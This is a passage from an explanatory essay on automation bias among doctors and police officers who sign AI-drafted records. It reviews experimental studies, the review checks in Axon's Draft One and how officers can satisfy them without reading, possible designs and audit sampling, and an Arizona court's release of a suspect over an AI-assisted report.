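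Psychologists studied this problem in aircraft cockpits long before language models existed. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick put 80 student volunteers in a basic flight simulator. Half the students watched the gauges unaided. The other half had the same gauges and a computer that alerted them when something needed attention. The researchers told this second group that the computer was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

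Six times, the computer gave no alert for an event that the gauges showed. Students without the computer responded to 97% of these events, and students with it responded to only 59%. Skitka and her colleagues called it an error of omission when a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. Another six times, the computer recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, and students followed the recommendation, an error of commission, 65% of the time.

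Reviewers can make errors of commission or omission when they sign AI-drafted records. A doctor makes the first kind if she signs a note with an invented "denies nausea", and the second if she doesn't notice that the note leaves out a penicillin allergy.

The students had the correct information in front of them throughout, but they seem to have relied on the computer's answer instead of looking at the gauges. An officer might likewise rely on a draft instead of replaying the video.

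Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found automation bias in both experts and novices. Practice, training and instructions to check didn't remove it. They explained the bias by how people divide their attention. Someone with several tasks gives less attention to whichever one the machine usually handles well, which is sensible most of the time. Even someone who has decided to check can look straight at contrary evidence without taking it in, so an officer could play the video and still miss the word "no".

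Their conclusion about training is a little too sweeping. In an experiment with two-person crews and people working alone, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Crews were as likely as solo participants to make either kind. The crew result is discouraging for audit firms, which rely on several people reading the same paper, although an audit manager reads separately from the preparer, unlike crew members who share a cockpit.

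Experience helps somewhat. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
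|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists rated mammograms wrongly more often than correctly when the system's suggestion was wrong. But a mammogram is harder to interpret than a sentence, and a radiologist who is unsure has a fair reason to defer to a system she believes is good.

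### Why a polished draft is hard to doubt

People tend to believe statements that are easy to take in. In a 1999 experiment by Reber and Schwarz, participants were more likely to judge a statement true if it was printed in a colour that stood out from the background. Language models write smooth, confident prose, so a similar effect could make their errors more believable. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern but found no study that had tested it directly.

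Ease of reading probably doesn't fully explain why people miss errors, because the AI-assisted reports in the Manchester police trial were harder to read than ordinary ones. Polished text may also mislead people because it lacks the usual signs of carelessness. A tired junior doctor's careless note often has a half-finished sentence or a misspelt drug name, which makes an experienced reader slow down. A language model writes its false sentences as neatly as its true ones, so the reader loses that warning.

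Citations can make a wrong answer look more trustworthy. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors, most of them experienced in dermatology, each answered 16 questions. They first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with extracts from the guidelines, textbooks or case reports it cited. They judged whether each source supported the AI's answer and could change their own.

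In 48 cases, a doctor's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. The doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the AI's, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the supporting citations at random. A doctor who already found the wrong answer persuasive may have been more inclined to think the source supported it. Still, the doctors had the sources on screen and had to assess them before giving a final answer, which is more checking than most signers do. Linking each sentence in a note to a passage in the transcript could mislead a doctor in the same way if the passage mentions the right drug but doesn't support the note's claim.

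### Rare errors and little time

People also miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. When half the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When only one picture in 100 did, they missed 30%. After seeing many bags without a tool, people stop searching sooner and become more willing to answer that nothing is there.

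Most drafts contain no serious error. At UC Davis, doctors found a potentially dangerous error in 5.3% of drafts, or about one in 19. A doctor who replayed a ten-minute recording for every note would have to listen for more than three hours, on average, to find each such error. She would also find some smaller mistakes, but the check would almost always seem like a waste of time.

Better software can improve the signed records even if it makes signers less alert. Suppose 100 drafts contain 40 errors and the signers miss a quarter of them, which leaves 10. If a newer model makes only 10 errors and the less alert signers miss half, 5 remain. But the signature is then weaker evidence that somebody checked, and the remaining errors will tend to be the plausible ones.

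Competing work makes the problem worse. Parasuraman and Manzey found that people become complacent about automation when they are also doing other tasks by hand. This applies to a doctor signing notes between patients or an officer finishing a report while listening to the radio. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people are also more likely to defer to an AI's output when it is harder to corroborate independently. For an officer, that is more of a problem with quotations than with number plates, which are easier to check.

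### Noticing what is missing

Omissions are even harder to notice, because the reader has to recall what is missing, as Biro's study of scribes pointed out. *For the record* reports that AI scribes omitted clinically relevant content from 3.45% of transcript sentences, alongside the fabrication rate of 1.47% of note sentences mentioned earlier. Fabrications were more likely to be dangerous: 44% could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 16.7% of omissions. But a transcript is much longer than a note, so dangerous omissions can still be more common. If a visit produces 150 sentences of transcript and a 30-sentence note, these rates imply about 0.9 dangerous omissions and 0.2 dangerous fabrications per visit.

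AI checkers of medical notes have the same difficulty, and so did the program that *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries* (2026) tested on summaries of software faults. Programs don't get tired, so reader fatigue is only part of the explanation.

In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six emergency doctors at a Seoul hospital wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases, first by hand and then, at least an hour later, by editing AI drafts. An audit of the drafts found one fabrication, which described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the doctors removed it, but the least experienced left it in.

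The audit also found omissions in six cases. Of the 36 notes doctors had written by hand for those cases, 21 left out the same item. The researchers took this to mean that the items weren't very important, which may be right. The result also means that a doctor can't be relied on to restore a fact she would have left out herself.

Five out of six is a much better catch rate than the doctors in Biro's study achieved, but it is based on a single error. The doctors in Seoul also had an advantage over someone who first learns of a case from the machine draft. They had written up the same cases by hand earlier, so they had already decided what each note should contain.

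### Doctors given faulty advice

Researchers have also run randomised trials in which doctors receive wrong advice from a language model. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors to diagnose six written cases. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output. Half could consult correct recommendations from ChatGPT. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

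The doctors offered correct recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read its advice was presumably larger. Time pressure probably doesn't explain much of the gap, since the doctors had 75 minutes, or more than 12 for each case.

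The trial does not show how much of the gap is due to automation bias. The comparison group received good advice, which may have raised its scores. A doctor in the other group who spotted and ignored every error would still have lacked that help, and might have scored lower for that reason alone. The trial would have needed a third group with no AI to measure the harm from bad advice.

Chanda and colleagues avoided this problem by recording each doctor's unaided answer first. After seeing the AI's answer, doctors changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones. Wrong advice therefore led some doctors to abandon correct answers, but overall accuracy still rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

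A later trial with 72 doctors and a newer ChatGPT suggests people can reject more errors than they usually do. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, doctors who saw an accuracy rating beside each recommendation scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendation. The rating came from three other language models, so it may have shown doctors which answers were wrong as well as making them check more carefully.

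A doctor who doubts a diagnosis has to rely on her medical judgement, while one who doubts a quotation in a record could check it against the recording. Errors in records should therefore be easier to correct once somebody suspects them, but that doesn't make anyone more likely to suspect them.

### When people trust the machine too little

People also reject correct machine output. In Chanda's study, the doctors were wrong and the AI was right in 171 cases, and the doctors failed to adopt the correct answer in 61 of them. The auditors in Commerford's experiment gave less weight to evidence when they thought it came from an AI.

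Editing can make a good draft slightly worse. In Song's study, independent doctors rated the drafts, the edited notes and the handwritten notes without knowing which was which. On a five-point scale, correctness fell from 4.45 for the unedited drafts to 4.38 for the edited versions, and completeness fell from 4.34 to 4.23. The doctors who edited the drafts made them more concise, so they may have cut facts along with the padding. These differences are small, and they disappeared when the researchers counted only the first time each rater saw a case. Both versions scored higher than the notes the doctors wrote by hand.

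Some larger studies found little sign of automation bias. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of an AI system that helps pathologists read images of lung tissue, in which accuracy fell after AI assistance in only 0.6% of observations. This seems to contradict the flight simulator study, in which students followed 65% of the wrong recommendations.

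The two percentages have different denominators. The pathology figure is a share of all observations, including the many in which the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone. The simulator figure is a share of only the occasions when the computer was wrong. Chanda's data allow both calculations. Doctors went from right to wrong in 3% of all their decisions, but they gave up a correct answer in 35% of the cases where the AI contradicted it with a wrong one. The 3% should matter more to a hospital deciding whether to buy the tool, while the 35% is the relevant figure for judging how much protection a human check provides when the machine makes a mistake.

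*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a chatbot used before patients saw a specialist had no effect on what the specialists wrote. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't, which counts against the idea that they copied its assessments. But these specialists wrote their own notes instead of signing a finished draft, and copying a machine's conclusion into a note takes more effort than leaving it in one.

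Taken together, the experiments show that people accept some wrong output and reject some right output, which doesn't support the idea that they believe whatever a machine tells them. They have trouble telling right output from wrong when they don't consult the source.

### What reading a draft does to memory

Reading the draft before writing anything down may change an officer's memory of the event, which he would otherwise use to check the draft. This is a particular problem for the police because, under Axon's default wording, the officer vouches that the report matches his recollection.

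In *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, Stanley (2024) argues for the ACLU that body-camera video and an officer's memory are separate sources of evidence, each of which can include things the other lacks. The officer may have smelled alcohol or sensed that a man was frightened, which a camera can't record. But information a person receives after an event can easily change what he remembers of it. If the officer starts from an AI summary of the recording, the report derives from the video instead of being a second source, and reading the summary can alter the officer's own memory.

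The psychology behind this is old and well supported. In *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (1974), Loftus and Palmer showed students films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) recounts that the answers depended on the verb in the question. Students estimated about 40 miles an hour when asked about cars that had "smashed" and about 32 when asked about cars that had "contacted" each other. In a second experiment, Loftus and Palmer asked students a week later whether there had been any broken glass. There had been none, but 16 of the 50 students who had heard "smashed" remembered some, compared with 7 of the 50 who had heard "hit".

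Psychologists call this the misinformation effect, and the University of Portsmouth's *Investigative interviews are key to solving crimes* ranks it among the most robust findings in cognitive psychology. It can occur at many points in a police draft, because the model chooses a verb for every action. If the model writes that a man "lunged" when he only stepped forward, the officer may come to remember a lunge.

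Language models can produce the effect too. In the 2024 study, 200 people watched a video of a robbery, and some then answered misleading questions from a chatbot. They formed about three times as many false memories as people who got no such questions, and 1.7 times as many as people who answered misleading questions in a written survey. In a separate experiment, reported in PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation*, misleading chatbots also made people less confident in their correct memories. That experiment tested only immediate recall, and a chatbot that questions someone has more influence than a page of text, so neither result applies directly to a police draft.

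One experiment, *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), gave 432 participants an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident to read and, a day later, an AI-generated police report about it. The researchers told a psychology convention in May 2026 that errors in such a report can distort people's memory of the incident (*Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?*). Two safeguards, one of which was having people actively review the report, gave only partial protection.

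This is the closest evidence on the ACLU's argument, and it supports the argument. However, the participants had only read about the incident. An officer who struggled with a suspect in a hallway probably has a stronger memory of it than someone who read a summary the day before. He may also read the draft within an hour or two, before much of that memory has faded. But he may have attended several similar calls that shift, which makes details easier to confuse.

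The best argument on the other side is that memory is often wrong and a recording can correct it. *Law and (rec)order*, a study of how body-camera footage affects memory, cites a small trial with eleven officers in which video reduced errors in what they recalled. Some officers want to watch their footage before writing because they fear that any inconsistency between report and video will damage their credibility (Anderson, 2025). If an officer honestly remembers a suspect saying "I'll kill you" and the recording has "I'll call you", almost everyone would want the report to quote the recording.

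A draft is less reliable than the footage, since it may contain errors that the footage doesn't. But most of its sentences are right, so reading it could still make an officer's account more accurate on average. Suppose he misremembers 10 details in 100 and the draft gets 5 wrong. If he adopts the draft's version of everything, his account will have 5 errors instead of 10.

He loses the chance to find those 5 errors. Before his memory changed to match the draft, the two would have differed on roughly 14 details in 100, and each difference would have shown a supervisor or a defence lawyer where to check the video. Now his memory contains the same errors as the draft, so comparing them reveals nothing. He can also honestly sign the statement about his recollection, because he now remembers what the draft says.

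Even an accurate transcript can mislead if the law depends on what the officer knew at the time. Stanley points out that a camera may pick up background speech the officer never heard, and that the draft could then supply a justification for a search after the fact. For example, a passenger might mutter "it's under the seat" while the officer is talking to the driver, and the officer might search the car without having heard it. The draft would quote the passenger correctly, and by the time of a hearing the officer may sincerely remember hearing those words before the search. Replaying the recording would confirm only that somebody said them.

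## Can software make the signer read, and how would anyone know?

Some of the tools that draft these records are also designed to make people check them. Axon's Draft One doesn't release a finished narrative until the officer has completed certain steps, which are listed in Axon's May 2026 user guide. Each step leaves evidence that the officer did something to the text, but how much this shows about whether the officer read it depends on the quickest way a tired officer could complete the step.

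### The checks in Draft One

An officer who tries to submit a report that still contains one of Draft One's bracketed prompts gets an error message. Clicking inside the brackets selects the whole prompt, so the officer can type the missing detail over it or, as EFF points out, just delete it.

A filled gap is fairly good evidence that the officer looked at that spot, but not that they read the sentences on either side. The false statement about threats in the Australian draft was a complete sentence with no brackets near it. Officers may come to assume that the software has marked everything that needs their attention, though nobody seems to have tested this.

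A department can also have Draft One insert "obvious errors" throughout the draft for the officer to find. The software then blocks the officer from copying or submitting the draft until the errors are gone. In one of Axon's examples, an international spy network is "a group of highly trained squirrels". In another, a criminal is sentenced to walk the plank in a community pool.

Removing these *seeded errors* means looking over the whole draft, which is more than the brackets require. But a skim is enough, because squirrels stand out in a burglary report, and a colleague who was never at the scene could remove them all. The seeded errors are much more like the frog in Heber City, which no officer would have signed anyway, than like the invented threat.

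Draft One also leaves the planted sentences out of the preview it first shows the officer, and adds them only when he moves the draft into his report. An officer who checked every line of the preview then has to reread the same text to find the nonsense.

Another optional setting sets a minimum amount of editing. The department chooses a threshold of 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the draft's words and decides whether to enforce it. If the threshold isn't enforced, an officer who has changed less than the recommended amount sees a pop-up saying so but can still submit the report.

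Deleting or moving words counts towards the threshold, as does any text the officer types in place of a bracketed prompt. Removing the prompt itself or a seeded error doesn't count.

Suppose an officer must change at least 10% of a 400-word draft. Filling four gaps with ten words each would meet that threshold. So would moving a 40-word paragraph from the end to near the beginning, which adds no information and could put the events in the wrong order.

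A high threshold causes trouble for careful officers too. At 40%, an officer who replays the whole video and finds two wrong words must still change another 158, and each needless change could introduce a mistake.

The rule also doesn't count work done before the draft exists. Draft One lets officers type or dictate missing details first, and Axon recommends this because the draft then needs fewer revisions. An officer who follows that advice gets a better draft but finds it harder to reach the threshold.

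Finally, the officer types his name under the acknowledgement statement, which takes a few seconds. This shows that someone using his login typed a name below a sentence saying he had reviewed the report in detail. He has to be at a computer, because Axon's mobile app won't submit a report that contains a Draft One narrative.

Ryan Davis, a police lieutenant in Covina, California, says in *Faster police reports, less paperwork* that these settings "ensure the officer is reading through the generated report". But with every check turned on, an officer given the Australian draft could describe the house in the bracketed spaces, delete the squirrels and type his name within a few minutes, without opening the recording. The report would still say that the woman had reported threats, though she had denied them.

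### Who decides which checks are on

Every Draft One user has to type their name and deal with any brackets in the draft. The seeded errors and the minimum amount of editing apply only if an administrator turns them on.

Axon's public descriptions make review sound more certain than that. Its 2025 product card, *Draft One*, lists "Required Human Review and Sign-Off" among the features. In July 2025 the company told the technology site Ars Technica that a human officer must edit, review and approve every report (Belanger, 2025, *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*). The software requires a sign-off, but it requires editing only if the draft has a gap, or if the department has chosen to plant errors or enforce a threshold. If reviewing means comparing the draft with what happened, no setting can require an officer to do it.

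An outsider who wants to know which checks a department uses generally has to ask it. In spring 2025, EFF sent records requests to dozens of agencies for their Draft One settings. Some supplied them, and others claimed an exemption under public records law. Among those that answered, Palm Beach County allowed the tool only for incidents without a criminal charge, and police in Frederick, Colorado, had turned off the automatic disclosure that AI had helped write a report.

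Frederick wasn't alone. In 2025 the journalist Tekendra Parmar reported in Mother Jones, an American magazine, that police agencies had quietly turned off tools that showed which reports AI had written. Marketplace's *Police departments are quietly disabling safeguards for AI-generated reports* (2025) adds that this can leave both prosecutors and defence lawyers unaware that AI wrote a report. Although a disclosure doesn't make an officer read his draft, a lawyer who sees one knows to ask whether he did. The prospect of that question is one of the few reasons an officer has to read carefully when nobody is watching.

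Draft One blocks reports on felonies and arrests by default, but departments can lift this safeguard too. Its product manager told Police Magazine that many agencies were already using it for felonies by September 2024, five months after its launch (*Axon's Report Generator*, 2024).

Even where the block is on, it relies on the officer's own answers about the type of incident, how serious the charge is and whether he made an arrest. If the software blocks a draft, he can change his answers and try again. Axon anticipated this, and its audit trail records the answers given with each request, but a supervisor has to check the trail to see, for example, that an officer changed a felony to a misdemeanour two minutes later.

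The checks can also fail. According to EFF, Axon told the Frederick police that its engineers had found a bug that let officers get around the safeguards at least three times. Axon deserves credit for finding and disclosing the bug, but a department that relies on the software to block unread reports may have no way of its own to notice when the block stops working.

Even without a bug, officers can copy up to half of a draft in short pieces before they sign. An officer could move about 200 words of a 400-word draft into his report in about five pieces, and those could include the most important sentence.

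### Why Axon built it this way

Noah Spitzer-Williams, who managed the product, told Police Magazine that Axon wants to save officers time, but that "it shouldn't be too easy to breeze through the experience", so the company added "friction points". The block on felony and arrest reports gives officers time to practise on easier ones. He said the software also performed well on serious cases, but Axon wanted agencies to opt in explicitly "because the stakes are so high".

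Departments buy Draft One to save time, and each check reduces the savings. Davis expects them to shrink as officers have to do more oversight. The checks in Draft One are quick, since deleting a planted error about a squirrel takes a second. Requiring officers to replay every quotation would improve accuracy far more, but it could easily take more time than the draft saved.

Axon also argues that Draft One mirrors how police have always written reports. In the statement that Belanger printed, the company says officers remain fully responsible for the content, as they are for reports they write themselves. It gives the same reason for not storing drafts by default, which a later section covers. In Axon's defence, no word processor ever tested whether an officer had reread his report. But an officer who types a report himself has to think of each sentence at least once, so the old process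 had a built-in check that he can skip with an AI draft.

### What happens when drafts need fewer edits

Axon plans to reduce editing further. According to Axon's *Detailed Description of Use Case*, officers in a department tend to make the same style and formatting changes, and Draft One will learn to make them itself. An AI model compares each draft with the finished report and extracts rules from the differences. The system then merges these into broader rules and keeps only those that appear in more than 60% of the department's draft-report pairs. For instance, if most officers change "the suspect" to "S1", future drafts could use "S1" from the start.

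This is sensible, because nobody benefits from officers making the same change 40 times a week. But it undermines the minimum-edit rule. Suppose officers usually change 50 words of a 400-word draft, 35 for house style and 15 to correct or add facts. Once the software handles the style, they change only 15 words, or just under 4%. They are checking the facts as carefully as before, but they now miss the 10% threshold, which is the lowest Axon offers. To submit the report, they would have to change 25 more words for no reason.

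A department in that position could make the rule advisory or turn it off. If the department keeps enforcing it, the rule measures officers' willingness to make trivial edits. If most officers met the threshold by changing "stated" to "said", Draft One might even learn to write "said" itself, and officers would have to find another word to change.

Without a threshold, the same plan would make the edit rate more useful. Officers would make fewer edits for house style, so a larger share of their edits would be corrections or additions. A supervisor could learn more from those edits but still couldn't tell from them which errors the officer had missed.

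Style may also be hard to separate from substance. Axon says the rules will capture recurring patterns of editing, never details of a particular case. But suppose most officers in a department delete small talk. A rule to leave it out would count as style, but it would also affect whether a prosecutor learns that the officer chatted with the driver for ten minutes before asking to search the car.

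### Linking each sentence to the recording

Some ambient scribes instead make checking quicker. Abridge, an American company that makes a scribe for hospitals, calls its version Linked Evidence. The doctor selects a phrase in the draft note, and the software shows the part of the transcript it came from and can play the audio. Amazon's HealthScribe, a service that other companies build scribes on, likewise links the sentences in its notes to the transcript.

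Draft One shows the transcript and the video beside the text, and Axon promotes this as a way to verify details. But Axon's guide describes no link from a sentence to its place in the recording. An officer who doubts a quotation has to find it himself, perhaps in 40 minutes of footage.

Links could save a lot of time. Suppose a visit lasts ten minutes and the note has 30 sentences. Listening to a ten-second clip for every sentence would take five minutes, half as long as replaying the visit. A busy doctor might be willing to check only the five sentences about drugs, doses and allergies, which would take 50 seconds, close to the 48 seconds per visit that scribes saved clinicians in Rotenstein's study.

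A link shows where a sentence probably came from, but the reader still has to judge whether the passage supports it. In Chanda's study, doctors with the cited sources on screen gave up most of their correct answers when they thought a source backed the AI's wrong one. The same could happen with a medical note. If the draft says a patient takes 50 mg of a drug and links to a conversation about that drug, a hurried doctor may take the link as confirmation without noticing that the patient said 15. Playing the audio would protect the patient better than glancing at the transcript, which may contain the same mistake.

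Links also don't help the doctor find omissions, because a missing allergy has no sentence to click on. A designer could reverse the links and highlight the parts of the transcript that no sentence in the note draws on. That would highlight the remark about penicillin at the end of the visit, but also the greetings, the repetitions and the conversation about parking, because a good summary leaves out most of a transcript. Software might pick out the passages that matter, but even the better method in the companion study to Fox's audit missed most of the notes with an omission.

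### Making people answer before they see the draft

With another kind of design, people must commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. Psychologists call such designs cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt the quick acceptance of whatever is on the screen.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several forcing designs with 199 people, who had to swap an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, some of them wrong. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others had to decide for themselves first, wait for the suggestion or click to ask for it. Participants using these forcing designs followed wrong suggestions less often than those who saw the suggestion and explanation straight away. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this tendency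 most, which is a problem for a company that has to sell software to the people using it.

Forcing people to answer first can also make them too stubborn. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right.

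With an X-ray, that stubbornness may do as much harm as good, because the radiologist can't easily tell whether their own reading or the AI's is right. This approach suits records better. If an officer writes that nobody mentioned threats but somebody does in the draft, he can play the recording. He doesn't need to be right the first time, as long as the disagreement leads him to check the evidence.

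Before seeing the draft of a police report, the officer might have to answer a short forcing prompt about why he stopped the car, what he saw before the search and whether anyone made threats. The software would save his answers and highlight any sentence in the draft that conflicted with them. The ACLU was concerned that the draft could change the officer's memory of the event, and this would preserve his memory before he read it.

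Draft One already has a step at roughly the right point. Before it writes anything, it suggests details the officer might add, based on the transcript. But he can press "Skip and generate draft", and the suggestions may already steer him towards the transcript's version of events. If he does answer, nobody can later compare his first account with the draft because, according to Axon, the software works his words into the narrative and doesn't store them separately.

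Departments may not want officers to save a separate first account, because it would take extra time and might embarrass an officer in court if he had misremembered something. It is probably not worth the trouble for a traffic ticket, but writing three sentences about why he searched a car would take an officer a minute or two.

### Measuring whether people read

A department checking whether its officers read their drafts would probably start with the software's existing records. Axon's usage reports count how many drafts each officer generates and how many he submits or copies, so that departments can "identify champions and target training". These figures measure how much officers use the tool, so a department can't tell from them whether an officer with high counts reads his drafts.

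The edit rate is a little more informative but still a weak measure of careful review, and it is even weaker where officers have to meet a minimum rate.

Timing is better evidence, but it mostly helps to show that an officer didn't read the draft. Axon's audit trail logs both the request for a draft and the signature. Reading 500 words takes about two minutes at an ordinary speed, so an officer who signs 40 seconds after requesting a draft of that length can't have read it properly. A gap of 40 minutes is harder to interpret, because he may have studied the draft or answered another call. Once officers know that somebody checks the times, they can also leave the window open for longer before signing.

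Axon quotes a sergeant in Fredericton, Canada, who said he had done eight reports in a night and doubted that they had taken more than 30 minutes in total, which is less than four minutes each. A standard Draft One report is 300 to 500 words and takes roughly one and a quarter to two minutes to read. He therefore had time to read each draft once and fix a few things, but not to replay much of the eight recordings. This is a satisfied customer's estimate, and his cases may have been simple ones that he remembered well. Axon uses the figure to promote the product, but a defence lawyer might use it as evidence that the drafts were not checked carefully.

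The activity logs that EFF examined show when a user accesses a piece of evidence, so a supervisor may be able to tell whether an officer opened the video after generating his draft. But Draft One displays the recording beside the text, so an entry might mean only that the video was on the screen. A log of which passages he played, and for how long, would be much more informative.

Seeded errors could measure reading directly if they were subtle enough to miss. Axon's are too obvious, and the software blocks a report until they are removed, so no submitted report contains any. A supervisor would learn much more from the number of times an officer tried to submit a report with the errors still in it, but the audit entries that Axon lists don't include blocked attempts.

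Airport security has used a more demanding version for decades. Software called Threat Image Projection occasionally adds a fake image of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. The software then displays a message telling the screener that it was a test and whether she spotted the fake, and the airport can work out what share of the fakes each screener finds. Screeners also see threats more often because of the fakes, which should help with the tendency to stop looking for things that hardly ever appear.

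A report-writing tool could do the same. In one draft out of 20, it might change "left hand" to "right hand", turn a denial into an admission, or delete a true sentence to test whether the officer notices omissions. After the officer signed, the tool would tell him what he had missed and restore the correct text before releasing the report.

One serious objection to this is that a single bug could leave a false admission in a real person's file, and Axon has already had a bug in its safeguards. Another is that a defence lawyer could tell a jury that the police had bought software that deliberately puts false statements into reports. Using old cases would avoid both problems, but officers would know they were being tested and would have no fresh memory of the event. A hospital could try the subtle version more easily, on copies of notes that nobody uses for treatment, though the doctors would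 have to agree to read them.

### How many records someone would have to check

An invented example shows how these measures differ. Suppose 5.3% of 1,000 AI-drafted medical notes contain one significant error each, the share that doctors found at UC Davis. Suppose also that the doctors who sign the notes catch 35% of those errors, the better end of the range in Biro's simulation with patient messages. Nobody has measured either figure for a hospital's signed notes, and the real ones could be quite different.

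On these assumptions, 53 drafts contain a significant error. Doctors correct about 19 of them and sign the other 34 uncorrected. The result depends heavily on the catch rate, as the table shows. The last row uses the result of Song's study in Seoul, where five of six doctors removed the one fabrication.

| Assumed catch rate | Drafts with an error | Corrected | Signed with the error |
|---|---|---|---|
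| 25% | 53 | 13 | 40 |
| 35% | 53 | 19 | 34 |
| 83% (five in six) | 53 | 44 | 9 |

Suppose the hospital had also planted an obvious error in every draft and blocked the note until the doctor removed it. In every row of the table, its records would show that doctors removed all 1,000 planted errors, so the hospital couldn't tell from them whether 9 or 40 faulty notes had gone into patients' files.

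To find out whether doctors read the notes they sign, somebody has to compare a random sample of signed notes with the recordings. The sample needs to be larger than one might expect, because if 34 notes in 1,000 are faulty, a check of 20 will find no faults about half the time. A manager running this check monthly could easily get a clean result and conclude that the doctors were reading carefully.

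Suppose the hospital wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its signed notes contain a significant error. It can be if someone checks about 300 notes drawn at random and finds no significant error. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of drawing 300 clean notes in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the error rate after a clean sample is three divided by the number of records checked.

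Even a good hospital would often fail this test. If only one signed note in 200 were faulty, a sample of 300 would contain at least one faulty note about 78% of the time. The hospital would then need to check about 475 notes in total, and find no other errors, to make the same claim.

The calculation also assumes that the checker finds every error. Checkers get tired too, and can miss errors when most of the notes they see are fine. If they miss a quarter of the faulty notes, the hospital needs a clean sample of about 400 notes instead of 300. At 15 minutes a note, checking them would take 100 hours. An AI checker could reduce the hours by flagging notes for a person to look at, but it would probably be least reliable at flagging omissions.

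Checking signed notes shows how many errors remain, which is what patients care about most. To learn how well the doctors review, the hospital also needs the original drafts, but a sample of 300 would contain only about 16 errors. If the doctors had caught 6 of them, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 61%. The main argument for planting subtle errors, despite the risks, is that it would narrow this range. If the doctors caught 35 of 100 planted errors, the range would be 26% to 45%.

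A police department would also have difficulty checking the reports that can do the most damage, because they are a small part of the total. Suppose one AI-drafted report in 20 involves a felony. A random sample of 300 would include about 15 felony reports, and if all 15 were clean, the department could rule out only an error rate above about 18% for felonies. It would have to sample felony reports separately, and they tend to have the longest recordings.

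## Will a court rely on an AI-drafted record that a human signed?

In autumn 2026 a court commissioner in Maricopa County, Arizona, released a man accused of drunk driving because the commissioner couldn't tell whether software had written the account of the arrest. Hatchett (2026), in *Maricopa County court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report*, reported the decision for the Phoenix television station ABC15. The order came from a first hearing and doesn't bind other judges, but other American courts will face the same problem as more officers sign text that a language model drafted.

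A state trooper had arrested the man on October 29 for allegedly driving about 100 miles an hour on an interstate. According to ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026), the trooper also reported the smell of alcohol on his breath, open containers in the car and all six signs of intoxication in roadside tests. These facts would normally be ample for probable cause.

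But the trooper's statement ended with a disclosure that it "was generated with assistance from Truleo AI" and reflected the officer's own observations. The commissioner, Daniel Fenzel, said he was "unable to meaningfully weigh" whether generative AI had written some or all of the factual allegations. In his written order, quoted in *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* (Henderson, 2026), he listed the officer's observations and even the signature among the things AI might have written.

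Fenzel said the case could still go forward, but he didn't decide whether the man was guilty, whether the report was accurate or whether a jury could hear the trooper's evidence. The man then missed his next court date, on November 12, according to Henderson.

The smell of alcohol shows why authorship can matter. Software that drafts from audio has no evidence of a smell unless the trooper mentions it. But a language model might add the phrase because it is common in drunk-driving reports, much as the model in the Carnegie Mellon example invented a refusal of medical help. No news report suggests that this happened in Arizona, and the disclosure stated that all the facts came from the officer. However, the disclosure would presumably have included the same stock sentence if the software had invented the smell and the trooper had overlooked it.

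The best argument against the order is that judges have long accepted sworn statements that somebody else typed or worded. If a trooper swears that he smelled alcohol, that is his evidence, whoever chose the words. Similarly, a representative of the Arizona Department of Public Safety, which employs the trooper, told ABC News that the trooper "remains the author of the report" and must check the draft against body-camera footage before a supervisor reviews it. If the trooper did check it, his statement deserved full weight. But Fenzel had no way to know, because the disclosure didn't mention any check against the footage.

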